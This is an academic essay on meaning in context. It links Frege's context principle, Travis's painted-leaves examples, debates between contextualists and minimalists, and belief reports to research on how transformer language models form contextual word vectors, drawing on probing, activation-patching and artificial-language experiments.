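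In the proof, the distance between the last vectors of two different texts depends so smoothly on the model's weights that only two cases are possible. Either the distance is zero for all weights, or it is zero only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of landing on it, just as a point thrown at random onto a page has no chance of landing on a given line. To exclude the first case, it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the texts, such as weights that make the last word attend almost entirely to the place where the texts first differ. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that training doesn't push the weights onto the thin set.

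They also looked for exceptions by comparing the last vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model. They then took the ten texts whose vectors were closest, added every possible next word to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a match. Their algorithm recovers a text one word at a time, trying candidates until the vector fits. From GPT-2's vectors at a single layer, it rebuilt 100 texts of 20 word pieces each without an error. The algorithm needs the vectors at every position. The last vector alone identifies the text in principle, but they leave finding an efficient way to recover the text from it to future work.

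None of this shows that the vectors preserve meaning. The theorem holds even for an untrained model with random weights. By contrast, Rivière and Trott found that the match between the Pythia models' vectors and people's judgements of word meaning rose sharply around the 1,000th and 2,000th training steps. A tenth of the texts that Nikolaou and colleagues rebuilt were random strings of word pieces, so their method recovers text equally well when there is no meaning to preserve.

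Preserving meaning also requires a word's vector to stay the same across contexts when its meaning does, and injectivity rules this out. Frege's sentences about Jupiter's moons and the letters of "Gold" both end in "four", so by the theorem the vectors for "four" differ, although the number is the same. Every GPT-type model would fail a test that allowed a vector to change only when the meaning does.

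### Reading off the grammar

A probe is a simple program that learns to read a property from a model's vectors. In one sense of "preserve", the vectors preserve any property a probe can find in them. In the best-known example, *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision* (2020), Manning and colleagues recovered approximate syntax trees from BERT, which had learned only to fill in missing words.

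A syntax tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "Ann drinks hot coffee", "Ann" and "coffee" depend on "drinks", and "hot" depends on "coffee". "Hot" is next to "drinks" in the sentence but two links away in the tree. The probe is a linear map that moves the vectors so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of links between them. In this sentence, a perfect probe might produce:

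drinks = (0, 0, 0), Ann = (1, 0, 0), coffee = (0, 1, 0), hot = (0, 1, 1)

The squared distance from "hot" to "coffee" is 1, from "hot" to "drinks" 2, and from "hot" to "Ann" 3, as in the tree. Joining the words closest together reconstructs the tree. Manning and colleagues fitted one map on sentences with trees drawn by linguists, and it worked to a surprising degree on other sentences.

This is stronger evidence than injectivity because the probe is so simple. An unlimited probe could recover the text and then work out its syntax tree, even from an untrained model. When a linear map succeeds, it shows that the information is easily accessible. But how simple a probe has to be is partly a matter of judgement, and this one was trained on linguists' syntax trees, so some of its success may be due to that training and not to BERT.

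A more serious objection is that the model may never use what the probe finds. One can estimate how long ago someone poured a cup of coffee by measuring its temperature, but nothing in the cup uses that information. Similarly, BERT's vectors might contain the tree as a by-product of something else. The same doubt applies to the word-sense classifiers in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, but that study also altered or disabled units to test whether the information plays a causal role.

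The same objection applies to the tensor product. We can recover Ann from (4, −2, 3, 1), but that doesn't show that a network does.

### Changing the vector

In the strictest sense, a representation preserves a meaning if changing the representation changes the model's behaviour as a change of meaning should. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tests something close to this with familiar words that a text temporarily redefines, as contracts often do. Suppose a text defines "coffee" as "hammer" and later includes a question about coffee. The right answer should fit a hammer, but the ordinary meaning of "coffee" favours a competing answer, such as "drink", and reduces the right answer's lead. A neutral version of the text has no such conflict.

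The researchers ran both versions through five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They then copied vectors from the neutral run into the run with the conflict, a method called activation patching, to see which would restore the lost lead. They restored nearly all of it by copying the vectors at three places together: the word being defined, the word in the definition that gives its new meaning, and the later word that prompts the answer. On average, copying all three worked better than copying any two. When the vector for the new meaning came from a different item, the recovery fell in every case tested. The effect therefore depends on the content of the definition and not just on having undisturbed vectors.

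This suggests that the temporary meaning of "coffee" depends on several vectors together, not just the vector for "coffee", at least in models of this size. The two senses of "school" were similar in this respect. The experiment is less conclusive about meaning itself, because the definition already contains the right answer. A model could succeed by copying the word "hammer" from the text without otherwise treating coffee as a tool. A stronger test would ask about something the definition implies but doesn't mention, such as whether one can drive in a nail with coffee.

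*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* reports that moving the vector for an ambiguous word into another text shifted the model's predictions in the expected direction. But a vector carries more than the word's sense. The vector for "bear" after "grizzly" may also carry information about grizzlies, which would shift the predictions too. To isolate the effect of meaning, one would also have to move vectors between texts that use "bear" in the same sense and check that the predictions change much less. The study did compare distances between vectors. In Llama-3.2-3B's middle layers, the typical cosine distance was 0.55 between a homonym's two meanings and 0.22 for words that only changed places, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". Word order alone is therefore unlikely to explain the separation,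 but the comparison doesn't show what the moved vectors carry.

One of the study's examples also can't be used to test the vector for "bank". "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" differ only after "bank", so a GPT-type model gives the word the same vector in both, and swapping the vectors changes nothing.

*Perturbation* (2026) changes the model instead of the vector. It trains the model to predict a made-up word, "glam", in place of "apple" in "He is eating an apple", then measures how this training affects other sentences. If the model distinguishes the fruit from the company, the training should mainly affect other sentences about fruit. For 20 ambiguous words, with 100 sentences each, the pattern of effects separated the senses. In three of the five models, it did so better than the vectors from the best layer. This is good evidence that differences in sense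 affect how a model learns, and the method doesn't require deciding in advance which part of a vector holds the meaning.

### Recombination in current models

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the usual description of the dispute between classicists and connectionists as one about compositionality isn't quite accurate. Systematicity is a fact about what someone can understand, and compositionality is one possible explanation of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who knows what "the kitten sleeps" means and how kittens relate to puppies, and who therefore knows what "the puppy sleeps" means. A compositional language would explain this ability, but the ability alone doesn't prove that the language is compositional.

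For a long time, researchers doubted whether networks were systematic at all. In a well-known 2018 test, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught recurrent networks commands such as "walk twice" along with the single word "jump", and the networks mostly failed on "jump twice". *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a survey by Russin and colleagues, reports that language models could by then write complex grammatical sentences and original computer programs, which many had thought impossible without compositional processing.

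The survey concentrates on two ways of getting networks to recombine what they have learned. One is to build a suitable structure into the network, and the other is metalearning, which trains a network on many small tasks until it becomes good at learning new ones. In 2023 Lake and Baroni used metalearning to train a transformer that combined new words about as systematically as people do. Russin and colleagues suggest that ordinary language-model training can be understood as a kind of metalearning. If so, the networks of 2018 failed mainly because of their training, not because networks can't recombine what they have learned.

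*Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* found that networks, like people, learn a language more easily when it is more regular. This predicts that networks will find the languages of small communities harder to learn, both because these languages tend to be less regular and because they tend to have less text to learn from.

These results rebut the claim that networks can't be systematic, but they don't provide the explanation classicists demand. Fodor and McLaughlin wanted systematicity to follow from how the mind is built, so that nobody could think "Ann loves Bea" without being able to think "Bea loves Ann". A transformer's design doesn't guarantee this. It permits a model that handles the first sentence but not the second, though training on a regular language makes such a model unlikely. A classical design doesn't guarantee it either, since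 a programmer can easily write a symbolic system with a rule that prevents Bea from being the lover. Classicists have to add that minds contain no such rules, and connectionists can likewise add that minds learn from regular surroundings.

Interventions could help to decide the remaining question of whether current models recombine anything that deserves to be called a constituent. One could find the change that turns "Ann" into "Cal" in the vectors for "Ann loves Bea", then make the same change in "Bea loves Ann" and in sentences that mention Ann on other topics. If the model's answers switched from Ann to Cal each time and otherwise stayed the same, then something that stands for "Ann" would be constant across the sentences in the way that matters for systematicity, however much the whole vector varied.

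## Painted leaves, when the sentence is not enough

Even if a model had something constant for every word and combined these constants without error, the result would not settle what a speaker has said, according to the philosopher Charles Travis. In his best-known example, a woman called Pia has a Japanese maple with reddish-brown leaves. She thinks leaves should be green, so she paints them and says, truly, "The leaves are green now." Then a botanist friend phones, looking for green leaves for a study of their chemistry. Pia says that the leaves on her tree are green and offers them, but this time what she says is false, although the leaves have not changed since her first statement.

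In the earlier cases, the sentence selects a meaning for "bank" or helps to create one for "alpaca". But Pia uses practically the same sentence both times, so the difference must come from outside it.

### A fixed meaning and a changing truth

In *Just What Is It That Makes Travis's Examples So Different, So Appealing?*, Hansen explains Travis's view that English words, including "green", have the same meanings on every occasion, but that these meanings only limit what people can use the words to say. What someone actually says is whatever a reasonable judge would take the words to say, given what the people involved are doing. Travis denies that anyone could list in advance everything such a judge has to consider.

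In another of his examples, Hugo says "The walls are beige" about white plaster walls painted beige. He has said something true if he and Odile are choosing a rug, but something false if the building's superintendent is looking for walls made of a beige plaster that gives off poison gas.

Travis allows that mathematics may be an exception. Zoltán Szabó's example is "The number is even", which is true on any occasion when said of the number four. Frege developed the context principle for number words, so his main case is one of the few that Travis's examples may not apply to.

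### Asking people about the leaves

Travis's argument depends on readers agreeing about when Pia speaks truly. Hansen worries that they may agree partly because Travis tells them the answer. The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined driving over a child's go-cart on the way to quell a riot, and had little doubt that he would have done so deliberately but not intentionally. Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla gave people versions of this story with Austin's comment, with the opposite comment, or with none. Reversing the comment reversed people's answers, and those who saw no comment did not agree with Austin. Travis's leaves example is also flawed because Pia's wording changes, since she says "now" only the first time.

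Hansen and Chemla therefore rewrote several of Travis's examples without his verdicts. In their version, a friend asks Pia for green leaves, either to decorate a stage set or to study leaf chemistry, and Pia gives the same answer to both requests. They varied the order of the examples and tested the answer "No, the leaves on my tree aren't green" as well. People's judgements still shifted in the direction Travis describes. The same happened with "There's milk in the refrigerator", when the only milk was a puddle and the hearer either wanted some for his coffee or had just cleaned the refrigerator. The shift appeared the first time people saw an example of either kind, but for sentences about what someone knows, it appeared only after they had seen several.

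Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz, in *Truth-conditional variability of color ascriptions*, showed each of 431 people a single version of the leaves story. Participants rated how far they agreed that Pia's claim was true, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the averages:

| Pia's words | For the stage set | For the chemistry study |
|---|---|---|
| "These leaves are green" | 3.63 | 2.52 |
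| "These are green" | 3.78 | 2.36 |

The second row shows a test of Agustín Vicente's proposal that the shift comes from the word "leaves". He thinks the noun is polysemous, like "book", and can concern either how leaves look or what they are by nature. If so, dropping the noun should have removed the effect, but the effect remained. Participants may have supplied the missing noun in their heads, so this result alone doesn't refute Vicente. Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz ran two more studies to address that possibility, and they describe the overall evidence against him as preliminary.

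The ratings support a shift more clearly than they support Travis's verdict that Pia's second statement is false, since an average of 2.52 is only half a point below the middle of the scale. In an earlier study, Ziółkowski also found the shift for leaves but not for walls, a kettle or apples, although the participants may have misunderstood the apple story. The effect seems real for leaves, but there is much less evidence that it occurs throughout the language, as Travis believes.

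### Filling a slot or adjusting a meaning

Travis argues against truth-conditional semantics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* defines it as explaining a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which the sentence is true, and a word's meaning by what it contributes to those conditions. This approach can handle "I", which refers to different people depending on who says it, because the word's meaning includes a rule that it refers to the speaker.

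Philosophers call this saturation. The word has a slot that the context has to fill. "Tall" may have such a slot too. In an example from *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Sita says that Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, is quite tall. What she says is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds, whose average height is between 102 and 109 centimetres, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

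In modulation, by contrast, the context adjusts a meaning that was already complete. "Green" doesn't obviously have a slot for whether paint counts, so many philosophers treat Pia's case as modulation. They disagree about how far it goes:

- Indexicalists hold that context affects what a speaker literally says only by filling slots. Some slots are hidden, and Jason Stanley has proposed grammatical tests for finding them.
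- Contextualists hold that modulation can affect what a speaker says with any sentence.
- Radical contextualists hold that it always does. In Recanati's version, a word's standing meaning is the wrong kind of thing to be part of what anyone says, as a knitting pattern is the wrong kind of thing to be part of a jumper.
- Semantic minimalists, including Emma Borg, Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore, accept that modulation often affects what a speaker says, but hold that the sentence has a literal content without it.

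Lepore and Cappelen define the radical position, which they attribute to Travis and John Searle, as the view that a sentence has no truth conditions even after we have settled its meaning and every contextual fact that its words call for. On this view, only a speaker's use of the sentence can be true or false. Lepore and Cappelen argue that people could not communicate if this were so.

Minimalists reply that Pia's sentence has the same thin content, *that the leaves are green*, on both occasions, and that semantics should describe that content and leave the rest to a theory of conversation. Cappelen and Lepore suggest that the thin content is what all uses of the sentence have in common. Borg has described it as what the sentence communicates when nobody modulates it, and more recently in terms of what speakers are liable for in choosing those words. Borg also insists that hearers can recover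 this content without working out the speaker's intentions.

Minimalists still have to say whether painted leaves make the thin content true. If painted leaves do, Pia told the botanist a literal truth that conveyed a falsehood, and if they don't, her remark after painting the tree was literally false but conveyed a truth. The experiments can't rule out either view, because participants may have been judging what Pia conveyed. But then the thin content does little to explain the original puzzle of why participants' answers changed.

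### One level above Frege

In *Contexts*, Mazzarella, Negro and Penco (2022) trace today's philosophical discussion of context back to Frege's principle. In his 2013 talk *On the North Sea Shore*, Travis goes further and calls Frege the source of the ideas that lead to contextualism about thinking. He relies on an 1882 letter in which Frege says that concepts come from taking apart a content we can judge true or false.

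Travis compares this with whitewashing a house. If the whole outside is white, so is every part of it, and you can divide it into parts in many ways. Similarly, the thought that Sid smokes makes truth depend on whether Sid smokes, and you can divide this into depending on how Sid is and depending on who smokes. The comparison breaks down in one respect, because someone can whitewash half a house, but truth can depend on who smokes only as part of some complete thought. Travis presents this as a version of the context principle, though he doesn't claim that Frege would have agreed that what counts as the same thought varies with the occasion.

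Eva Picardi objected that Travis's "context" includes much more than Frege had in mind, and Cariani finds her case compelling. The wording of the *Grundlagen* supports her objection. In §60 Frege writes that it is enough if the sentence as a whole has a sense, whereas Travis's examples are supposed to show that it isn't enough. Recanati, in *Literalism and Contextualism*, describes contextualism as the view that a sentence expresses a determinate content only in the context of a speech act. This has the same form as Frege's claim in §62, with the sentence in place of the word and the speech act in place of the sentence.

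Frege's principle and Travis's claim are independent. In Hodges's toy language, words get their meanings from sentences, so Frege's principle holds. But each sentence has one truth value whoever utters it, so Travis's claim is false of that language. Someone could also hold that every word has its meaning by itself but that what speakers say with their words depends on the occasion.

The title of Travis's talk comes from §26 of the *Grundlagen*, where Frege deals with a similar variation. Suppose the North Sea measures 10,000 square miles, and people later draw its boundaries differently. Frege says that the old content would stay true, though a false one might take its place. Travis would describe Pia's two statements in much the same way, as different things said in the same words. But in Frege's example people decide to use "North Sea" for something else, whereas Pia and her friends haven't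 redefined "green".

In *Der Gedanke* (*The Thought*, 1918), Frege admitted that the words alone don't always express the whole thought. To grasp what someone says with "today", a hearer must know when they said it. The situation matters here, but only to supply the time. Picardi (2010) grants the contextualists more, arguing that the use of proper names is also partly context-sensitive. But Picardi's objection about the 1884 context principle seems right. Travis can claim Frege's priority of whole thoughts, but the idea that thoughts depend on occasions is his own.

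### Where a transformer would stand

*Are machines radically contextualist?* (Nefdt 2023) proposes that meaning in machines is best interpreted as radically contextualist at the metasemantic level, which concerns why expressions mean what they do. Hansen finds a metasemantic part in Travis's view too, on which words say what they say because of the reactions of reasonable judges. That can hold for "even" and "odd" as well, although the reactions to them never vary. So someone could accept a radically contextualist account of where meaning in machines comes from without expecting every word to contribute something different each time.

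Grindrod looks at the vectors themselves and places transformers between minimalism and radical contextualism. Nothing in the design limits how self-attention can change a word's vector, so he counts transformers as contextualist. An input vector doesn't need any special feature to be changed this way, so he counts the change as modulation and rejects indexicalism. But he doesn't think transformers are radically contextualist, because an input vector is a list of numbers of the same length as a contextual vector, so it has the right format to be part of an interpretation.

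Grindrod also gives evidence that input vectors carry meaning. In one version of BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "horses" (cosine similarity 0.68), "dog" (0.43), "cattle" (0.38) and "bike" (0.35). Some multilingual models give similar input vectors to translations of the same word. In a 2022 study by Suganami and Shinnou, a transformer that used word2vec vectors as its input vectors was just as accurate at classifying documents. Grindrod says transformers resemble minimalism here, since minimalism also gives each word a usable standing meaning. Unlike minimalism, transformers almost always modify that meaning.

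The argument from format is weak because a transformer adds each layer's result to the old vector, which requires lists of equal length whatever the numbers stand for. A postcode and a telephone number might both have seven digits, but they represent different things. The evidence about neighbours is better, since it concerns what the vectors contain, but a radical contextualist could accept all of it. Radical contextualists grant that words have standing meanings but question whether what a speaker says is ever exactly what those meanings provide.

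It is also doubtful that every change in a word's vector counts as modulation, since the vectors for "four" and "the" change even when their meanings don't. If a new vector were enough for modulation, every use of "the number is even" would involve modulation, though Travis himself may exempt that sentence from it.

The architecture also does not exclude slots. Training could give "tall" a query that matches words for comparison classes, such as "five-year-old". This query would be very like a slot that the context fills, while "green" might have no similar query for paint. Whether a model distinguishes saturation from modulation would then depend on its learned weights, but Grindrod's argument concerns only the architecture.

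Grindrod's conclusion also affects Cappelen and Lepore's claim that radical contextualism would make communication impossible. He points out that an artificial system would count against this claim if it worked in a radically contextualist way and still acquired some of the abilities needed for communication. If he is right that transformers keep a robust standing meaning for each word, transformers can't be that system.

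### "Birds fly"

Minimalists need standing meanings for sentences as well as for words, and a transformer doesn't explicitly provide any. Grindrod compares "Birds fly" by itself with "London is the capital of England. Birds fly." The vectors for "birds" and "fly" differ between the two texts, even though the added sentence is unrelated to birds.

Because of softmax, even irrelevant words affect a word's vector. In the toy version of self-attention, "birds" is (1, 1) and "London" is (1, −1). The vectors are perpendicular, so their dot product is 0. But softmax raises e to the power of each score, and e to the power of 0 is 1, so "London" still gets some weight. "Birds" has a score of 2 with itself, which makes the weights 0.88 for "birds" and 0.12 for "London". The vector for "birds" moves from (1, 1) to about (1, 0.76), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original. A trained model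 can make the effect of an irrelevant word tiny, but only masking sets its weight to exactly zero. A GPT-type model masks later words, so "London" gets zero weight only if "Birds fly" comes first.

One could treat all the vectors of a sentence together as its meaning, but they would also contain information about London. Grindrod thinks models probably encode some notion of sentence meaning across their vectors, since chatbots can tell us what individual sentences mean. Nobody has yet shown what it looks like. He suggests that someone might extract it, since Manning and colleagues recovered syntax trees from BERT.

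Letting context cross sentence boundaries fits Frege's principle badly, but a model needs it to handle Travis's cases. If the sentence before "The leaves are green" says that a chemist wants leaves for a study, that should affect how the model interprets "green". A model that processed each sentence separately would treat Pia's two answers alike. The difficulty is that the mention of the chemist should change the interpretation and the mention of London should not, and a change in the vector doesn't show whether the model has made that distinction.

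### Surrounding text and surrounding situation

*The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* uses "co-text" for the text around a word and "context" for everything that bears on its interpretation, including what people are doing. The botanist on the telephone in Travis's story is part of the context but not the co-text. According to the article, language models have access only to co-text and therefore don't understand meaning. They can still make up for much of the missing context, because people wrote the texts in real situations and the patterns in those texts reflect those situations.

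The experiments on people suggest that co-text can convey much of the context that affects interpretation. Hansen and Chemla's participants read a few lines describing a situation, without seeing a maple or speaking to a chemist, and their judgements shifted. This shows that a written description of a situation can affect interpretation, and a model can receive the same description. But the participants also knew from experience what paint does to a leaf, so the result doesn't show that text alone could have taught them to respond this way.

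The article extends its claim to pictures and sound, on the ground that these also reach the model as text. That is hard to accept for current models that take in images, since many of them divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch from its pixels, without first converting the image into words. A defender could reply that the model still only turns numbers into other numbers, but that is a different objection. It would apply to any computer, whatever its input, and doesn't depend on a contrast between text and situation.

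Images don't help much with Pia's leaves, though, because a photograph of the painted tree looks the same whether a decorator or a chemist is asking. Travis mainly adds to the sentence the activity that the words belong to, and a picture of the objects may not show what anyone wants them for.

A model that acts has more information than one that only continues documents. Suppose someone asks it to order leaves for a laboratory, and the laboratory rejects the painted ones. The model's words are then part of an activity with consequences, some of which it can detect. Much of this information will still reach it as text, and someone else chose the purpose. The distinction between text and situation therefore holds best for a model that only continues documents, and less well the more a model observes and does. The distinction can't settle whether taking part in an activity in this way amounts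 to understanding.

A model's own output also raises the question of what is said. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* points out that what speakers literally say with words like "tall" often depends on their intentions. If a chatbot has no intentions, nothing seems to determine whether its "Malik is quite tall" compares him with other children or with everyone. On Travis's view the problem is smaller, because a reasonable judge can consider the whole exchange. If a parent has asked about children's clothes sizes, the judge will take the comparison to be with children. This answer still requires the chatbot's output to count as a use of words on an occasion, which the sceptic may deny.

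### Testing a model on the leaves

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives Travis's pairs of stories to a language model and examines its vectors. The nearest studies test something else. *Pragmatically Informative Color Generation by Grounding Contextual Modifiers* (2020) trained models to produce the colour for phrases such as "dirty green". That task tests which shade a phrase picks out, but the paint on Pia's leaves may already be the right shade. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that "truth directions", the directions in a model's vector space that separate true statements from false ones, are sensitive to context. Researchers might use these directions to test the leaves example, but they would need careful controls, since an irrelevant sentence might also move the directions.

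*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) collected ratings from 0 to 7 from 128 native English speakers and several language models, giving both the same instructions and the same sentences, with or without a short context. Its sentences are conditionals, but the method would also work for "These leaves are green" after a request from a decorator or a chemist. A third version could add an irrelevant sentence about London, to measure how much the ratings and vectors change anyway. The stories would have to be new, because philosophers have written so much about Pia's maple that a model may reproduce their verdict.

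If a model's ratings shifted as people's do, the next step would be to find where the model represents the difference. One could copy the vector for "green" from the decorator's story into the chemist's and see whether the model now rates the painted leaves as green. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the model could still use the vectors for "chemistry", which appears earlier in the text.

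## Words in reports of belief

Pia's two statements about her leaves differ because her friends wanted different things, but in a report of what someone believes, the difference comes from words in the sentence itself. Frege argues in *On Sense and Reference* that the words after "Copernicus believed that" do not stand for what they ordinarily do. This is probably the closest his writing comes to the idea that a word's meaning changes with its sentence, so it's a natural place to look for a match with contextual vectors.

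### A mountain with two names

Janssen recounts an example from a letter that Frege drafted in 1914 but never sent. Two explorers see the same mountain from different sides. One calls it Ateb and the other Aphla, and only later does anyone discover that there is just one mountain. Suppose that the first explorer has seen snow on the summit and has never heard of Aphla. Then we have four sentences:

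1. "Ateb has snow on its summit" is true.
2. "Aphla has snow on its summit" is true, because it is about the same mountain.
3. "The explorer believes that Ateb has snow on its summit" is true.
4. "The explorer believes that Aphla has snow on its summit" is false.

Exchanging the names doesn't affect the truth of the sentence in the first pair, but it turns a truth into a falsehood in the second. Philosophers call a position where this can happen an opaque context.

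Frege held that a sentence's truth value stays the same when we replace a part with another that has the same reference. The second pair looks like a counterexample. Frege's answer is that "Ateb" in sentence 3 refers to its ordinary sense, the way the mountain is presented to someone coming from one side, and not to the mountain itself. "Aphla" in sentence 4 refers to a different sense. Swapping the names therefore changes the reference, so the truth value can change. In a report of belief, the truth value is sure to stay the same only if we replace "Ateb" with an expression that has the same ordinary sense.

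Whole clauses also change their reference. By itself, "the orbits of the planets are circles" refers to a truth value, but after "Copernicus believed that" it refers to a thought. Frege pairs this report with another, that Copernicus believed the sun's apparent motion to come from the earth's real motion. The first embedded clause is false, because the orbits are ellipses, as Frege says elsewhere in the essay. The second is true, although Janssen says that the two have the same truth value. Both reports are true, so the truth of a report doesn't depend on the truth of the clause inside it.

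A report of belief is about what someone thinks, so Frege has a reason to say that its words stand for parts of a thought, independent of the need to explain why substitutions fail. Carnap objected that the theory gives each name a sense, a sense of that sense, and so on, and that it allows a name to refer to several things at once. Frege's sentence "Bebel fancies that the return of Alsace-Lorraine would appease France's desire for revenge" illustrates the second objection. It expresses both that Bebel believes this and that the belief is false. The words after "that" occur only once, but they must have their shifted reference in the first thought and their ordinary reference in the second, much as one occurrence of "school" had to cover a building and an institution.

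### What changed after 1884

In 1884, Frege held that we should look for a word's meaning in the context of a sentence and, on some readings, that the word gets its meaning from that context. In 1892, he argued that in certain constructions a word refers to its ordinary sense instead of its ordinary reference. A belief report therefore makes "Ateb" refer to a sense the name already had, and it does the same to every word in the reported clause. It doesn't create a meaning for the name or select one from a list of unrelated meanings, as a sentence does for "bank".

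On Janssen's reading, Frege relaxed the context principle in 1892 but never gave it up, because he always thought of a word's meaning as the meaning it has within a given sentence. The evidence comes from letters and unpublished papers. In an 1880 paper on George Boole's logic, Frege compares concepts to atoms, which never occur alone. He notes in a footnote that Wilhelm Wundt uses the same image, and Janssen found that it first appears in the 1893 edition of Wundt's book. Frege must therefore have returned to the passage after 1892 and kept the comparison.

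This is careful historical work, but the later evidence is mixed. In a letter of about 1902, Frege writes that "a + b" has no sense of its own and only helps to express a sense in equations such as "a + b = b + a". In the same letter, he calls "2" and "3" proper names that each designate a definite number. Janssen accepts that Frege had moved some way towards compositionality by 1914, but only to a weak version, in which a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings its words have *within that sentence*.

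The shift in belief reports doesn't support Janssen's view that Frege kept the context principle of 1884. A community could give every word a sense and a reference by decree, one word at a time, and still have a verb like "believes" that shifts them. The shift therefore doesn't show that words get their content from sentences.

Janssen also concludes that no compositional theory can capture Frege's views, because Hodges's theorem requires expressions with the same meaning to be interchangeable everywhere. This conclusion follows if each word must have the same meaning in all sentences, but a theory can drop that requirement and keep the rest.

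### One dictionary for each type of context

Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Pure Quotation and General Compositionality*, start from quotation, where the problem is even plainer. Cicero and Tully are the same man, but "'Cicero' has six letters" is true and "'Tully' has six letters" is false. They follow a remark of Frege's that words in quotation marks stand for words. Their solution is to assign meanings not to expressions alone but to expressions together with a type of linguistic context. One can write the rule as

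μ(α(t₁, …, tₙ), c) = r(μ(t₁, c₁), …, μ(tₙ, cₙ))

Here μ(t, c) is the meaning of expression t in a context of type c, and α is a grammatical rule that combines the parts t₁ to tₙ. The parts have context types c₁ to cₙ, which may differ from c. These types and the operation r depend only on α and c. So the meaning of a complex expression in a type of context depends on the grammatical rule that built it and on the meanings of its parts, each in its own type of context.

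For the mountain, two types are enough. Call them o, for ordinary, and b, for belief:

μ(Ateb, o) = μ(Aphla, o) = the mountain

μ(Ateb, b) = the ordinary sense of "Ateb"

μ(Aphla, b) = the ordinary sense of "Aphla"

The rule for "believes that" puts the clause after it into type b. We can exchange the names in sentence 1 because they have the same meaning in type o, but we can't exchange them in sentence 3 because their meanings differ in type b. Pagin and Westerståhl show that we can equally describe this as several assignments of meaning instead of one, like a set of dictionaries with a rule for when to switch.

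This also suggests an answer to Carnap's first complaint. In "Dot believes that the explorer believes that Ateb has snow on its summit", the inner clause can stay in type b, so two dictionaries are enough however deeply the reports are nested. Dummett made the related proposal that a word should keep the same sense in every context. Janssen replies that Frege did not choose this, but that is not an objection to the theory.

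The rule constrains a language only if there are few types of context and the grammar determines which one applies. If every sentence could have its own type, any language would satisfy the rule. This is a demanding standard for contextual vectors, because a transformer produces a slightly different vector for "Ateb" in almost every text. To match the theory, the vectors would need a part that changes between "Ateb has snow" and "she believes that Ateb has snow", stays the same across belief reports, and changes in a similar way for other names.

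### A language in which "true" can mean false

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this kind of dependence on context makes a language harder to learn. The paper calls a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same denotation (what it stands for) wherever it can occur. Merrill and others had earlier proved that a learner can in principle work out which expressions of such a language are equivalent, if it can check whether two expressions have the same denotation in a given context.

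Their transparent language contains only T (true), F (false), "and", "or", "not" and brackets. They trained two small transformers on it from scratch, one built like GPT-2 and one like RoBERTa, each with about 87 million weights. The training text was 819.2 million equations between sentences with the same truth value, such as (T and F) = (F or F). Neither T nor F ever made up a whole side of an equation, so no equation directly stated whether a sentence was true.

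The second language has the same grammar, but "(not T)" also makes every T in the expression beside it mean false, and "(not F)" makes every F there mean true. For example, "((not T) or T)" is true in the first language because its second half is true. In the second language, the last T means false, so both halves are false, and so is the whole expression.

Wu and colleagues then tested the models on new sentences in two ways. They trained a probe to predict from the vectors of two sentences whether both had the same truth value. They also checked directly whether each model gave the correct truth value a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent on both tests.

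| Model and test | Transparent language | Context-dependent language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, probe | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-2 type, direct | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| RoBERTa type, probe | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| RoBERTa type, direct | 95.4% | 50.4% |

All four scores fell, and the RoBERTa-type model dropped to chance. The GPT-2-type model averaged 82.5 over five runs of the probe, but one run failed completely, so the other four must have averaged about 90.

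The experiment doesn't quite isolate dependence on context, because the second language also takes more steps to calculate. Separating the two would require a transparent language that takes just as many steps. The context-dependence is also very regular. If we count "(not T) or …" and similar patterns as grammatical rules of their own, four types of context cover it, one for each combination of whether T and whether F has changed its meaning. So the second language can satisfy Pagin and Westerståhl's rule, and a small GPT-2-type model learned a good deal of the language.

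The training text mattered at least as much as transparency. When the equations were sampled independently, a simpler probe scored only 50.5 per cent on the GPT-2-type model's vectors, even for the transparent language. Adding trivial equations such as a = a raised the score to 92.7 per cent, and also adding the reverse of each equation raised it to 98.8. Ordinary text rarely contains sentences like "Corgis are corgis", so success with the artificial language may not carry over to English.

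### Lao and the official language of Laos

Wu and colleagues prove that a compositional language with opaque contexts can't be strongly transparent. If "Superman" and "Clark Kent" had the same denotation everywhere, "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" and "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" would combine the same meanings in the same way, so they couldn't differ in their truth conditions. Frege reasons in essentially the same way about the mountain and reaches the same conclusion, that something in the sentence must change what the names contribute.

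They then tested the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT on pairs of English sentences that differed only in whether they used a name or a description. The pair "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" counted as equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" did not, because she may not know that Gagarin was the first. They used only facts that the model could complete, so that missing knowledge about Laos, for example, would not explain a failure.

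A probe on the sentence vectors scored 100 per cent, but it could do this just by detecting verbs like "wants". Wu and colleagues therefore joined the two kinds of clause, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". Every sentence then contained both kinds of verb, and the answer depended on which clause contained the change. The scores fell to 50.4 per cent for GPT-2 and 51.0 per cent for BERT. Cosine similarities between the sentence vectors didn't distinguish the two kinds of verb either. After further training on more than 10,000 labelled examples, both models reached nearly 100 per cent, though they may have learned some other shortcut.

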